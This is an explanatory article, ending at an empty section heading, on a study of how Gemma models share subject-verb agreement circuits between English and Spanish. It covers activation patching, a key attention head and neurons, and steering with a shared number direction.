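# Subject-verb agreement circuits in Gemma across English and Spanish

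## The question, the models and the sentence pairs

A subject-verb agreement circuit is the set of parts inside a language model that makes it continue "the executive" with "has" and "the executives" with "have". Most large language models handle several languages, many of which have a similar rule. A model that writes correct English and Spanish has to apply each language's version. In *On the Similarity of Circuits across Languages*, Ferrando and Costa-jussà (2024) investigate whether Gemma 2B, a small open-weight model from Google, does this with a separate set of parts for each language or one set for both.

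Javier Ferrando was then at the Universitat Politècnica de Catalunya and Marta R. Costa-jussà at FAIR, Meta's AI research laboratory. They first presented the work at a workshop on mechanistic interpretability at ICML 2024, a machine learning conference. Mechanistic interpretability is the attempt to reconstruct step by step how a trained network computes its outputs. The paper appeared in November 2024 in the Findings of EMNLP, a conference on language processing. The published version covers only Gemma 2B, but a version they posted online in October 2024 also covers the larger Gemma 7B and the newer Gemma 2 2B.

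Ferrando and Costa-jussà compared the two languages because researchers had by then worked out circuits for only a handful of tasks, usually one task in one model, and it was unclear whether the findings would carry over to other settings. If models used a separate circuit for each language, researchers who had explained a behaviour in English would have to start again in Spanish. The two found that Gemma uses largely the same components in both languages, and that a single direction in the model's vector space encodes the subject's number in both.

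### Agreement in English and Spanish

English marks agreement in few places. A regular verb adds "-s" in the third-person singular of the present tense and otherwise has the same form for every subject, so "the manager helped" and "the managers helped" use the same verb form. "To be" is an exception because it also changes in the past tense, between "was" and "were". The article "the" is the same for singular and plural nouns.

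Spanish marks number on the verb in every tense, and also on articles and adjectives. For example, "el ingeniero era" (the engineer was) becomes "los ingenieros eran" in the plural. Because the verb ending largely identifies the subject, speakers often omit the subject or put it after the verb.

In both languages, agreement is harder when other words come between the subject and the verb. In "the executives that embarrassed the manager have", the subject is "executives", but the noun nearest the verb is "manager", which is singular. A system that matched the verb to the nearest noun would produce "has". Linguists and computer scientists have long used sentences like this to test whether a network uses sentence structure or relies on word order and common patterns.

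### The parts of a transformer

Gemma is a transformer, the design behind most current language models. It first cuts the text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words from a fixed vocabulary, and turns each token into a vector. That vector is the start of the residual stream, the running vector at each token position. Every layer adds its output to the stream, and later layers take their input from the sum. If x is the stream at some position, one layer (leaving out a rescaling step) does this:

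x′ = x + attention(x and the streams at earlier positions)

x″ = x′ + MLP(x′)

The attention part consists of several heads, each of which moves information from earlier token positions to the current one. Agreement depends on these heads because the subject's number enters the model at the noun, but the model uses it several tokens later to predict the verb. The MLP (multilayer perceptron) works on one position at a time. Each of its neurons computes a single value from the stream and adds a fixed vector, scaled by that value, back into it. Gemma 2B has 18 layers, numbered 0 to 17, with about 16,000 neurons in each MLP. L13H7 means head 7 in layer 13, and MLP13 means the MLP in that layer.

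After the last layer, the model converts the stream at the final position into one score, or logit, for every token in the vocabulary. For a singular subject, the logit difference is the score of "has" minus the score of "have". This equals the natural logarithm of the ratio of their probabilities, so a difference of 2 means that "has" is about seven times as likely as "have", and a negative difference means that the wrong form is more likely.

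A circuit is the subset of these components, with the connections between them, that produces a given behaviour. Researchers usually use activation patching to test whether a component belongs to a circuit. They run the model on two sentences whose subjects differ in grammatical number, a clean one and a corrupted one. They then copy a single internal value from the clean run into the corrupted run and measure how far the prediction moves towards the verb that fits the clean sentence. Finding number information in a component is not enough to show that it belongs to the circuit, because the model may not use that information.

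### Agreement neurons before 2024

Two earlier studies looked for agreement neurons that several languages share. Mueller, Xia and Linzen (2022), in *Causal Analysis of Syntactic Agreement Neurons in Multilingual Language Models*, translated English test sentences into French, German, Dutch and Finnish. They examined two multilingual models: XGLM, which predicts text from left to right as Gemma does, and multilingual BERT (mBERT), an older type of model that fills in blanked-out words. They set one neuron at a time to the value it would have had if the subject's number were reversed, and measured how much this favoured the wrong verb form. They then compared the 30 neurons with the largest effect for each language and sentence type. These sets overlapped across languages more than expected by chance in XGLM, but rarely did so in mBERT. Even in XGLM, most of the agreement neurons were specific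 to a single language.

A year later de Varda and Marelli (2023), in *Data-driven Cross-lingual Syntax*, got a more favourable result for mBERT and for XLM-R, a similar model with more training data. For each of English, German, French, Hebrew and Russian, they trained a simple classifier to tell correct from incorrect verbs using the activity of one layer, and picked the 100 units, out of 768, that the classifier relied on most. Two such lists would share 13 units by chance. In mBERT, they shared about 25 on average when the subject was right next to the verb. In XLM-R, when a long stretch of text separated the subject from the verb, ten units appeared in the lists of all five languages, where far fewer than one would be expected by chance. Hebrew, the only non-Indo-European language of the five, overlapped least with the others.

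The disagreement over mBERT probably comes from the methods. De Varda and Marelli ranked units by how much information about grammaticality they hold, Mueller and colleagues by how much they change the model's choice of verb, and a unit can do the former without the latter. De Varda and Marelli themselves concluded that the contribution of their shared neurons was "not decisive in agreement processing". (The counts do not compare directly with those for Gemma either. In the older work a neuron is one coordinate of the vector that a layer hands on, while in Gemma it is a unit inside the MLP.)

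Both studies ended with lists of shared neurons, which don't show where those neurons get the subject's number or whether the path from noun to verb is the same in each language. Two languages could share a dozen neurons near the end of the model and still rely on different attention heads to bring the information there. Ferrando and Costa-jussà traced the path this information takes from noun to verb.

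### Why Gemma

They chose Gemma because its vocabulary of 256,000 tokens is large enough to hold many non-English words whole. Activation patching copies a value from one position in the clean run to the same position in the corrupted run, so the words in the two sentences must line up. If a tokenizer, the program that cuts text into tokens, kept "ingeniero" whole but split "ingenieros" in two, every later word in the plural sentence would sit one position further along, and patching would copy values between words that do not correspond. Split verbs would also be a problem. The model scores one token at a time, so if two verb forms began with the same piece, the score for that piece could not distinguish them.

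In earlier work, Mueller and colleagues had wanted to include XLM-R, but its tokenizer split so many of their nouns and verbs that they had to leave it out.

Ferrando and Costa-jussà acknowledge that results on Gemma may not hold for other families of models, and the two models they added later are both Gemmas. Google also trained the first Gemma models mainly on English text, which would favor learning good mechanisms for English and reusing them for Spanish where they fit. A model trained on equal amounts of both languages could have learned a separate mechanism for each, so shared parts in Gemma would be weaker evidence about such a model.

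### The sentence pairs

The English sentences come from *CausalGym* (Arora, Jurafsky and Potts, 2024), a benchmark for comparing methods that change a model's behaviour by intervening on its internals. *CausalGym* adapts SyntaxGym, an older collection of English grammar tests. SyntaxGym had fewer than 50 items per test, and half of the sentences in its agreement tests were deliberately ungrammatical. Arora and colleagues kept the grammatical sentences, cut each one off just before the word the model must predict, and turned what remained into templates with slots. To make a pair, their program puts a singular noun in the subject slot of one sentence and a plural noun in the other, then fills the remaining slots with the same words in both.

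Ferrando and Costa-jussà used the subset agr_sv_num_subj-relc, in which a relative clause separates the subject from the verb. The noun inside the clause is the same in both sentences of a pair, so a model that matched the verb to the nearest noun would choose the same verb form for both and get one wrong. The task is not hard, though. Arora and colleagues measured 85% accuracy on it in a model with 31 million parameters, far smaller than Gemma 2B.

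No Spanish counterpart existed, so Ferrando and Costa-jussà made one. They asked GPT-4 for nouns and verbs, removed every word that Gemma's tokenizer splits into multiple tokens, and arranged the rest in the same pattern as the English sentences. The table shows their example for each language, with the verb forms that fit.

| | Clean input | Verb | Corrupted input | Verb |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| English | The executive that embarrassed the manager | has | The executives that embarrassed the manager | have |
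| Spanish | El ingeniero que ayudó al cantante | era | Los ingenieros que ayudaron al cantante | eran |

The Spanish sentence means "the engineer who helped the singer was". Like the English sentence, it has six words before the main verb. The two pairs are not equivalent, because changing the subject between singular and plural changes only the noun in English but three of the six words in Ferrando and Costa-jussà's Spanish example: the article (el, los), the noun, and the verb of the relative clause (ayudó, ayudaron). Spanish grammar requires all three changes.

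This affects what patching can show. In English all the information about number enters at one token, so restoring that token restores all of it. In Spanish, restoring the noun leaves two other words plural. The Spanish pairs also permit a shortcut. The plural verb "ayudaron" is closer to the gap than the subject is, and a model could get the answer right by giving the next verb the same number. A change in the article is hard to avoid, but the extra verb could have been avoided by adapting another CausalGym subset, which has a prepositional phrase in the middle ("the guard behind the managers"). In a Spanish version of that subset, only the article and noun would have changed. The difference between the languages matters most when comparing early token positions. It matters less at the last position, where the number information has to arrive in either language, whichever words it came from.

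Ferrando and Costa-jussà do not give the size of the dataset for either language or list the Spanish nouns and verbs. CausalGym provides 400 training and 100 evaluation examples per task, made by using 200 and 50 sampled pairs in both directions, but Ferrando and Costa-jussà do not state how many of these they used in the Gemma experiments. The only count in the published paper is the 50 examples from which they derived the English number direction. Without a count for Spanish, readers cannot tell whether an average covers hundreds of different sentences or a few repeated nouns.

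The design has some limits. The verbs to predict are all present or past forms of "to be" and "to have". In English that leaves "is/are", "was/were" and "has/have", since "had" is both singular and plural. These words are irregular and among the most frequent in the language, so a model could memorise the three contrasts without learning a general rule about the ending "-s". The single-token requirement also favours common nouns.

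A model is less likely to have memorised sentences built from templates than ones from a corpus, as Mueller and colleagues pointed out about their own templates. But every sentence here has the same construction. This is a limitation because Mueller and colleagues found that their models used partly different neurons depending on whether the subject was right next to the verb or at a distance. A circuit for "the executive that embarrassed the manager has" may not be the whole circuit for "the executive has". The templates also leave out what is most distinctive about Spanish, the sentences with the subject after the verb or with no subject at all.

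English and Spanish are both Indo-European, share an alphabet and much vocabulary, and normally put the subject first. Mueller and colleagues had defended a similar choice of languages by arguing that neurons not shared by similar languages are unlikely to be shared by any languages. That reasoning works for a negative result, but Ferrando and Costa-jussà's result was positive, and they say it may not extend to more distant languages. Testing whether it does requires wider designs such as *Shared Circuits for Shared Grammar* (2026), which has 29 languages in its main analyses.

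## Locating the components that carry subject number

Gemma 2B has 144 attention heads and nearly 300,000 MLP neurons. Ferrando and Costa-jussà combined two measurements to find the ones that carry the subject's number to the verb. Activation patching measures a component's total effect on the prediction, including its effects through later components, while direct logit attribution measures only what the component itself adds to the output scores.

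### Activation patching

Patching takes three runs of the model. In the clean run the model processes "The executive that embarrassed the manager", and the researchers store the output of every component. The corrupted run, on the same sentence with "executives", provides a baseline. In the patched run the model processes the corrupted sentence again, but the researchers overwrite one component's output with the stored clean value. Every later layer then computes as usual from the altered stream. As a formula:

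AP_c = m( f(x), f(x | do(f_c(x) = f_c(x̃))) )

Here x is the corrupted input, x̃ the clean input, f(x) the model's prediction and f_c(x) the output of component c. The "do" means the researchers set this output by hand. The metric m measures how the prediction changes, and Ferrando and Costa-jussà used the logit difference.

Some invented numbers show how this works. Suppose the logit difference is 3.0 in the clean run, so that "has" is about 20 times as likely as "have", and −2.5 in the corrupted run, where "have" is about 12 times as likely as "has". After patching one head, it is 0.8. The patch has moved the score by 3.3 out of the 5.5 that separate the two runs:

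(0.8 − (−2.5)) / (3.0 − (−2.5)) = 3.3 / 5.5 = 60%

The model now assigns "has" a higher probability than "have", although the subject in its input is still plural. *Shared Circuits for Shared Grammar* uses this kind of fraction to put different languages on one scale. Ferrando and Costa-jussà report average logit differences instead.

Probabilities would be a worse measure than logits. Heimersheim and Nanda (2024) point out in *How to use and interpret activation patching* that components add vectors to the residual stream, so their effects on logits roughly add up. An increase of 2 logits, however, can raise a probability by 1 percentage point or by 40, depending on the starting probability.

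Researchers can also patch the whole residual stream at one token position, between two layers. Repeating this for every position and layer shows where the information about subject number is at each depth.

### Direct logit attribution

Direct logit attribution needs no patched run. The model gets its output scores by multiplying the last residual stream by the unembedding matrix W_U, which has one column for each token in the vocabulary. Since the stream is a sum of component outputs, one can multiply each output by W_U separately and compare the two verbs:

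DLDA_c = f_c(x̃) W_U[:, g] − f_c(x̃) W_U[:, b]

Column g belongs to the verb form that fits the clean sentence, and column b to the form that does not. If a head's output adds 0.5 to "has" and 0.2 to "have" (again invented numbers), its direct attribution is 0.3.

The calculation is slightly inexact because the model rescales the stream before the final multiplication. In *How does GPT-2 compute greater-than?* (2023), Hanna, Liu and Variengien checked a similar shortcut against patches that let a neuron affect only the output. The two methods gave nearly the same results for the neurons except in magnitude, so the ranking of components is more reliable than the exact sizes of their contributions.

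A head could easily have a patching effect of 3.3 and a direct attribution of 0.3. This happens when the head writes a signal that has little direct effect on the output scores, but that later components convert into a preference for one verb. Patching includes this indirect effect, which direct attribution leaves out. The gap between the two measures depends on depth. *The Hydra Effect* (McGrath et al., 2023) found that removing an early layer had a large total effect and almost no direct effect, while removing one of the last layers had only a direct effect, because few components come after it.

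The opposite mismatch can also occur. A component that favours "has" regardless of the subject gets a high direct attribution on singular sentences, but patching it changes nothing because its output is the same in the clean and corrupted runs.

### From noun to verb in English

Ferrando and Costa-jussà first patched the residual stream. In the early layers, the subject noun is the position that matters, and patching in its clean value strongly shifts the prediction toward the clean verb. In the middle layers, "that" and "embarrassed" also hold information from the subject. Layer 13's attention carries the number to the last position, "manager", where the MLPs, above all MLP13, then act on it.

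The English words "that" and "embarrassed" have the same form after singular and plural subjects, so Gemma must have copied the subject's number to them. Pythia-1b, an open model with 16 layers, also does this. In *The Emergence and Sparsification of a Syntactic Circuit*, Yao, Boguraev and colleagues (2026) studied agreement in Pythia-1b using phrases like "the key to the cabinet" and found that some neurons at the preposition carry the subject's number.

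Patching each head separately at the last position showed that L13H7 has the largest effect, followed by L17H4. L17H7 has a negative effect, meaning its clean value makes the model less likely to choose the verb that fits the clean sentence.

To find out where the two helpful heads get their information, Ferrando and Costa-jussà averaged their attention over the dataset. They weighted each token by how much the head actually moves from it, since a head can attend strongly to a token and copy almost nothing. L17H4 focuses on the subject noun. L13H7 attends broadly to the context, with a slight focus on "that". (The paper has "what", apparently a slip, as its example sentence contains no such word.)

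Somewhat surprisingly, the most important head, L13H7, does not attend mainly to the subject. A likely explanation is that by layer 13 the subject's number is also available at "that" and at the verb of the relative clause, and L13H7 reads it from there. Ferrando and Costa-jussà did not test this, but they could have done so with path patching, which changes only what one component passes to one other component.

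They do not explain what L17H7 is for either. Researchers have found heads in other circuits that work against the correct answer, and Yao and colleagues found neurons in Pythia-1b that seem to oppose agreement. Heimersheim and Nanda warn that such components make a circuit hard to evaluate, because a circuit with half of the helpful components and none of the harmful ones can appear to reproduce the model's full performance.

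Direct attribution produces a different ranking. Attention in layers 13 and 17 contributes substantially, but most of the direct contribution comes from MLP13 through MLP16, with MLP13 contributing the most. Much of L13H7's effect therefore seems to come from supplying these MLPs with the subject's number.

### Neuron 2069

A single neuron, number 2069, accounts for most of MLP13's contribution. In Ferrando and Costa-jussà's charts of individual neurons, the scale goes up to 0.6 logits for MLP13, 0.2 for MLP15 and 0.1 for MLP16.

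This neuron favours plural verbs when its value is positive and singular verbs when it is negative. In an older type of MLP, a neuron could not do this equally well in both directions, because its activation function cuts off nearly everything below zero. Gemma uses a gated MLP:

GMLP(x) = ( g(x W_gate) ⊙ x W_in ) W_out

The symbol ⊙ means that the model multiplies the two vectors entry by entry. For a single neuron, with its own columns w_gate and w_in from the two input matrices, this comes to

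value = g(x · w_gate) × (x · w_in)

The model then multiplies the neuron's row of W_out by this value and adds the result to the residual stream. Ferrando and Costa-jussà label the function g "GeGLU", but Noam Shazeer, who introduced the design in *GLU Variants Improve Transformer* (2020), uses that name for the whole gated unit and calls the function GELU. GELU leaves large positive numbers almost unchanged and turns large negative ones into almost zero.

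The gate mostly determines whether the neuron is active, and x · w_in determines the sign. If the gate input is 2 and x · w_in is 1.5 (invented numbers), the value is about 2.9. If x · w_in is −1.5, the value is about −2.9, and the neuron subtracts its output vector instead of adding it. With a gate input of −3, the value is close to zero in both cases. GELU is slightly negative for inputs just below zero, so a weakly negative gate input produces a small value with the opposite sign to x · w_in. Gerstner and Schütze (2025), in *Understanding Gated Neurons in Transformers from Their Input-Output Functionality*, found that this matters for some neurons.

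L13H7 can feed neuron 2069 even though both are in layer 13, because attention comes before the MLP within a layer. To test the link, Ferrando and Costa-jussà computed, for every sentence, the dot product of L13H7's output at the last position with the neuron's w_in. It was negative for singular subjects and positive for plural ones. Three neurons in MLP16 (971, 4408 and 7540) showed a similar pattern. The head's outputs also separate singular from plural along their first principal component (PC1), which Ferrando and Costa-jussà later used for steering.

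The plot for neuron 2069 shows only the product with w_in, not the one with w_gate, so it shows which sign the head pushes the neuron towards but not how active the neuron is. The neuron must be active on these sentences, because its direct contribution is large.

Ferrando and Costa-jussà then listed the tokens that the neuron's output vector promotes most. At positive values, these are "are", "were" and variants such as "Are" and "weren" (the start of "weren't"). At negative values, they include "is", "has" and "was". They report that the neuron also correctly separates singular from plural forms of the Spanish verbs in their dataset.

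The neuron is less consistent outside the dataset. Its list for negative values, the "singular" side, also includes the plural verbs "sembrano" (Italian, "they seem"), "continúan" (Spanish, "they continue") and "gardent" (French, "they keep"). This hardly matters in an English sentence, where those words are very unlikely anyway, but in an Italian sentence with a singular subject, the neuron would raise the score of a plural verb. The neurons that read the number signal are therefore less language-neutral than the signal itself.

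### The Spanish circuit

The Spanish results look much the same at the last position:

| | English | Spanish |
|---|---|---|
| Layer at which attention brings the number to the last position | 13 | 13 |
| Main heads that favour the correct verb | L13H7, L17H4 | L13H7, L17H4 |
| Head that works against it | L17H7 | L17H7 |
| MLP with the largest patching effect | MLP13 | MLP13 |
| Other MLPs with large direct contributions | MLP14, MLP15, MLP16 | MLP15, MLP16, MLP17 |

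The match is harder to judge at earlier positions because the verb of the relative clause changes along with the subject in the Spanish pairs.

The main difference at the last position is that MLP17, in the final layer, contributes notably more in Spanish than in English. Ferrando and Costa-jussà found neurons there that are specific to languages other than English, and examined one, neuron 1138. With a singular subject, L13H7's output has a negative product with the neuron's gate weights, and the neuron stays off. With a plural subject, the gate product is positive and the product with w_in is negative, so the neuron takes a negative value. This promotes plural verbs in several languages, including Italian "avevano" (they had), Spanish "poseen" (they possess), Portuguese "terão" (they will have) and French "ont" (they have).

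Neuron 1138 may partly correct neuron 2069. "Sembrano" and "continúan" are in both neurons' lists. When the subject is plural, neuron 2069 has a positive value and so lowers the scores of these two words, while neuron 1138 raises them. Ferrando and Costa-jussà do not discuss this overlap. Measuring how much the correction matters would require an experiment on Italian sentences, or on Spanish sentences with a wider range of verbs. The 29-language comparison in *Shared Circuits for Shared Grammar* cannot show this because it covers only attention heads, not MLPs.

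Other researchers have also found language-specific processing in late layers. Harrasse, Draye and colleagues (2026), in *Tracing Multilingual Representations in LLMs with Cross-Layer Transcoders*, trained small models on English, German, French, Arabic and Chinese. They then trained a second network, the cross-layer transcoder, to reproduce the outputs of each model's MLPs using features, units of which only a few are active at a time. For every feature they calculated how evenly its activity was spread over the five languages:

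H(f) = − Σ p_l log p_l

where p_l is the share of the feature's activity that falls in language l. A feature that is active in only one language scores 0, and after normalisation one that is equally active in all five scores 1. In the 12-layer models the average was low in the early layers, high in the middle and lower again towards the end. Some late features were active on 50 to 100% of the tokens in their language. When the researchers switched off these features for one language and added those of another, the correct word in the new language rose in the model's ranking, though it usually took further adjustments to bring it to the top.

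Neuron 1138 fits this pattern because it is in Gemma's last layer and promotes almost only non-English words. But its activation also depends on the subject's number, whereas the late features that Harrasse and colleagues manipulated mainly indicate the text's language.

Work by Harrasse and colleagues weakens, but doesn't remove, the objection that Gemma might share components only because Google trained it mostly on English. They varied the share of English in the training data from 90% to 20% and trained one model on no English, and the middle layers were shared between languages every time. However, they did not study agreement or Spanish, and their features stand in for MLPs, whereas in Gemma an attention head brings the number to the verb.

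### The larger and newer Gemma models

Ferrando and Costa-jussà repeated the patching in two other models. L13H7 corresponds to L19H3 in Gemma 2 2B and to L22H6 in Gemma 7B. Each is its model's most relevant head in both English and Spanish, and its outputs separate singular from plural along one direction. The heads' depth is more informative than their numbers, because the order of heads within a layer is arbitrary. (Pythia-1b's main agreement head also happens to be L13H7.) The three Gemma models have 18, 26 and 28 layers, so the head is roughly four-fifths of the way up in each.

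Ferrando and Costa-jussà report no analysis of individual neurons in the two added models, so it is unclear whether these models have counterparts to neurons 2069 and 1138.

### What the patching does not test

Copying clean values into a corrupted run shows whether a component is sufficient to restore the right answer, but not whether the model needs it. Heimersheim and Nanda explain the difference with two cases. If either of two heads can deliver the number alone, patching either one restores the answer, but removing either one does no harm. If the model needs both heads, patching them one at a time restores nothing, and the search misses them. Copying corrupted values into the clean run would have tested for necessity, but Ferrando and Costa-jussà patched only from clean to corrupted.

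The effects of different components also overlap. MLP13's clean output already reflects what L13H7 wrote in the clean run, so one cannot simply add the two effects. Patching also reveals only components whose output depends on the subject's number. It misses components that lead the model to predict a verb regardless of number, because they work the same way in both runs.

Removing L13H7 would not give a clear answer either, because later components often compensate for a missing one. Heimersheim and Nanda cite an estimate from *The Hydra Effect* that this compensation offsets about 70% of the loss. *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models* (2024) found that the final rescaling step offset around 30% of a removed head's direct effect on average across many layers. In Gemma, L17H4 might partly compensate for the loss of L13H7, since it attends to the subject noun itself.

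*From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a text on the theory of deep learning, lists four kinds of evidence for a circuit: patching restores the behaviour, removing the circuit destroys it, a simpler replacement circuit preserves it, and the effect carries over to new examples. Ferrando and Costa-jussà found the first kind in their component search. They did not test the whole circuit in isolation, so it is unknown how much of Gemma's agreement behaviour the components they identified explain.

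Yao and colleagues ran a test of this kind on Pythia-1b, in English only. Their circuit consists of one attention head and 18 neurons. When they replaced each component's output with its average, the model's preference for the correct verb fell from 3.48 to 0.76 on a logarithmic scale, a drop of 78%. When they instead inserted the values from the sentence with the opposite number, the preference moved 83% of the way to its value for that sentence. The circuit did about as well on sentences with relative clauses like those in the Gemma study and somewhat less well on Wikipedia sentences, but it failed when an adverb such as "often" came before the verb. Yao and colleagues do not consider the circuit complete, because a second head and the neurons at the preposition also carry some number information.

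## Testing whether the English direction works in Spanish

Patching showed that L13H7 brings the subject's number to the last position in both languages, but not whether it writes English and Spanish number along the same direction of the vector space. Patching copies the head's whole output, so it would give the same result either way. To find out, Ferrando and Costa-jussà took a direction from English sentences and used it to change Gemma's predictions in Spanish.

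### From the head's outputs to a direction

They obtained the direction by principal component analysis (PCA), which finds the direction along which a set of vectors varies most. On each English sentence, L13H7 outputs one vector of 2,048 numbers at the last position. PCA subtracts the average of these vectors from each of them and then finds the unit vector v (a vector of length 1) that makes this sum as large as possible:

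Σ ( (h_i − h̄) · v )²

Here h_i is the head's output on sentence i and h̄ is the average output. The dot product in the sum is the sentence's projection, meaning its position along v. The v that maximizes the sum is the first principal component, PC1.

Singular and plural sentences form separate groups along PC1, in both English and Spanish, even though PCA receives no information about which subjects are plural. The sentences also differ in their nouns and verbs, so PC1 could have captured some difference in meaning instead. The dataset makes a separation by number more likely, because every sentence has a partner that differs from it in number, but the result still means that number is what varies most in this head's output.

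The separation along PC1 does not yet show that the model uses PC1, since later components could read grammatical number from another part of the head's output. Clear separation in both plots also does not show that the languages share a direction, since each could have its own. Ferrando and Costa-jussà do not report the angle between the English and Spanish components, which would have been a quick check.

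### Steering Spanish sentences

Instead they tested the English direction by steering. While Gemma processed a Spanish sentence, they changed the head's output at the last position, n:

Attn_n^{13,7} ← Attn_n^{13,7} ± α PC1_English

The coefficient α sets the size of the change, and they chose it on a separate validation set. Because PC1 has length 1, adding α times PC1 raises the projection onto PC1 by exactly α and does not change the components orthogonal to PC1.

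An invented example in two dimensions shows the effect. Let PC1 be (0.6, 0.8) and let the head's output on a singular sentence, after subtracting the average, be (−3, −1). The projection is −3 × 0.6 + (−1) × 0.8 = −2.6, on the singular side. With α = 5, the new output is (−3, −1) + (3, 4) = (0, 3), and its projection is 2.4, on the plural side. (Which side is plural is arbitrary, because PCA determines a line but not which way it points. In Gemma 2B, plural turned out to be the positive side.)

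The head's output goes straight into the residual stream, so this intervention amounts to adding the vector to the stream just before MLP13. It therefore tests the components after the head. If they read Spanish number from a different direction, the English vector should hardly affect the choice of a Spanish verb.

Adding the English direction to Spanish sentences with singular subjects made Gemma prefer the plural verb on average, and subtracting the direction from sentences with plural subjects made Gemma prefer the singular.

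Ferrando and Costa-jussà also list the ten most likely next tokens for one Spanish sentence. Before steering, the list included the singular verbs "era" (was) in fourth place, "es" (is) in ninth and "fue" (was) in tenth. After steering, all three were gone, and the plural verbs "son" (are) and "eran" (were) were in seventh and tenth place. The other words barely changed. "Se" (a reflexive pronoun), "de" (of), "en" (in), "y" (and) and "del" (of the) were in both lists. The vector therefore seems to change the verb from singular to plural without much effect on the other likely tokens.

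This is only one example, however, and steering may also have made all forms of "to be" somewhat less likely. After steering, the highest-ranked plural form is three places below where the highest-ranked singular form was before. A logit difference would not show this, because it stays the same if both verb forms' logits fall by the same amount.

### The asymmetry in Gemma 2 2B

Ferrando and Costa-jussà repeated the test in Gemma 2 2B, steering the output of its corresponding head, L19H3. Subtracting the English direction from Spanish sentences with plural subjects again made the model predict a singular verb. Adding the direction to sentences with singular subjects greatly reduced the preference for the singular verb but did not reverse it, and they do not discuss why.

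The model may mark plural subjects and treat singular as the default. *Encoding and Propagation of Grammatical Number in Large Language Models* (Solinsky and Pakhomov, 2026) found signs of this in English. It used sparse autoencoders, networks that rewrite a model's vector as a sum of a few features chosen from thousands. In Pythia-70M, a very small model, nearly all the features that distinguished singular from plural nouns were high for plural nouns and low for singular ones.

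They then looked for such features in the embeddings of Gemma-2-2b, the vectors each token starts with. For each feature, they took its value at a singular noun and inserted it at the plural counterpart, and vice versa. They measured how far the model's preference between singular and plural verbs moved towards its value for the other sentence, where 0 means it didn't move and 1 means it moved all the way. The table gives the results for the strongest feature in each of the two larger models they examined.

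| Model and sentence type | Plural to singular | Singular to plural |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2-2b, relative clause | 0.56 | 0.26 |
| Gemma-2-2b, prepositional phrase | 0.47 | 0.25 |
| Llama-3.1-8b, relative clause | 0.46 | 0.69 |
| Llama-3.1-8b, prepositional phrase | 0.33 | 0.67 |

In Gemma-2-2b, removing the plural mark works about twice as well as adding it. The steering test found the same asymmetry in the same model, but this only suggests a link because the interventions differed. Solinsky and Pakhomov intervened in English, at the subject noun before the first layer, while Ferrando and Costa-jussà intervened in Spanish, at the last position in layer 19. Llama-3.1-8b also complicates the explanation, because nearly all its number features mark the plural too, yet adding the mark works better than removing it.

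PC1 cannot show whether L19H3's signal is two-sided, because PCA subtracts the average. A head that wrote 0 for singular and 8 for plural would have projections of −4 and 4, the same as a head that wrote −4 and 4. In the older Gemma 2B, where steering worked both ways, L13H7's full output pushes neuron 2069 in opposite directions for singular and plural subjects, which looks more like a two-sided signal. Ferrando and Costa-jussà do not report this measurement for L19H3.

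A simpler explanation is that Gemma 2 2B may prefer the singular verb after singular subjects more strongly than it prefers the plural verb after plural ones. The same α could then reverse the plural preference but not the singular one. Results for several values of α would have shown whether a larger one reverses both.

### Missing controls

Ferrando and Costa-jussà do not report a control that steers with a random vector of the same length. Any large enough change to the residual stream can disturb a prediction, and that alone might shrink a logit difference. The missing control therefore matters most for the incomplete flip in Gemma 2 2B. It matters less for Gemma 2B, where adding the vector pushed the verb towards plural and subtracting it pushed the verb towards singular. A random vector in 2,048 dimensions is nearly at right angles to any particular direction, so it would probably need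 a much larger α to produce both effects.

Arora and colleagues included random vectors when they compared methods on English sentences in Pythia models. They scored each method by how much it changed the log odds between the two possible next words, so 0 means no effect. In Pythia-1b, random vectors averaged 0.03 over 29 grammatical tasks and PCA averaged 2.07, which multiplies the odds by about eight. But they moved the activations only as far as the two sentences of a pair differed along the chosen vector. That distance is tiny along a random vector, whereas steering moves the activations by α whatever the direction. Their baseline is encouraging for PCA but does not replace the missing control.

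Like the patching, steering does not show that Gemma needs the direction. Schiffman (2026), in *Transformers Converge to Invariant Algorithmic Cores*, tested whether models need such a direction in English by removing one from each of six models, including Gemma-2 9B. His method favours directions along which the activations vary a lot and a small change strongly affects the choice of verb. PCA uses only the variation. In every model he found a single axis in the late layers that controlled agreement.

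Schiffman measured agreement as the probability that a model prefers plural verbs more strongly for a plural sentence than for a singular one, so 0.5 is chance. The score was at least 0.91 when he kept only this axis, at most 0.25 when he removed it, and at most 0.10 when he reversed the activations along it. For "The key next to the cabinets", reversal lowered the probability of "is" from 0.51 to 0.01 and raised that of "are" from 0.06 to 0.75. He found the axis using only "is", "are", "was" and "were", but reversing it also affected other verbs when the models wrote freely, producing phrases such as "artificial intelligence have".

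These results make a single number direction in Gemma more plausible. They give less support to using PCA to find it, because the PCA direction was not both necessary and sufficient in Schiffman's comparison. However, he applied PCA to the whole stream at the last position, where much more than number varies, while Ferrando and Costa-jussà applied it to one head they had already chosen for its effect on agreement.

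The 2024 test also covers only Spanish sentences steered with an English direction. It does not include English sentences steered with a Spanish direction, or any third language.

### Shared features in larger models

In *Large Language Models Share Representations of Latent Grammatical Concepts*, Brinkmann, Wendler and colleagues (2025) looked for directions shared across 23 languages. They studied Llama-3-8B, whose training text was more than 90% English, and Aya-23-8B, built for those 23 languages. For each language and grammatical concept, such as number, gender or tense, they trained a classifier on activations from the middle of the model. They used sparse autoencoders to find the 32 features that most influenced each classifier.

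The lists for different languages overlapped by up to 50%, measured as the features in common divided by all the features on either list. For two lists of 32, a 50% overlap means about 21 features in common. The lists overlapped more for concepts that occur in many languages, including grammatical number, than for rarer ones. The overlap was similar in the two models, which agrees with Harrasse and colleagues' finding that sharing does not depend on the training text being mostly English.

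When Brinkmann and colleagues switched off every feature that appeared in the lists of at least two languages, the classifiers' average accuracy in Llama fell to 61%, close to chance. Switching off only the most widely shared quarter of these features lowered it to 64%, so a small set of very general features accounts for most of the drop.

Brinkmann and colleagues noticed, however, that some features with a large effect on a classifier had little effect on the text the model wrote. So they also steered Llama while it translated between English, French, German and Turkish. Changing one feature was often enough to change the number, gender or tense of the translation, usually without affecting the other two. For some concepts, though, one feature was often not enough. They also had to tune the intervention's strength for each concept and language, and some interventions produced nonsense.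 Ferrando and Costa-jussà's result is cleaner, but their task was easier because they only had to change the model's preference between two given verb forms at one position.

### Directions learned in one language and tested in others

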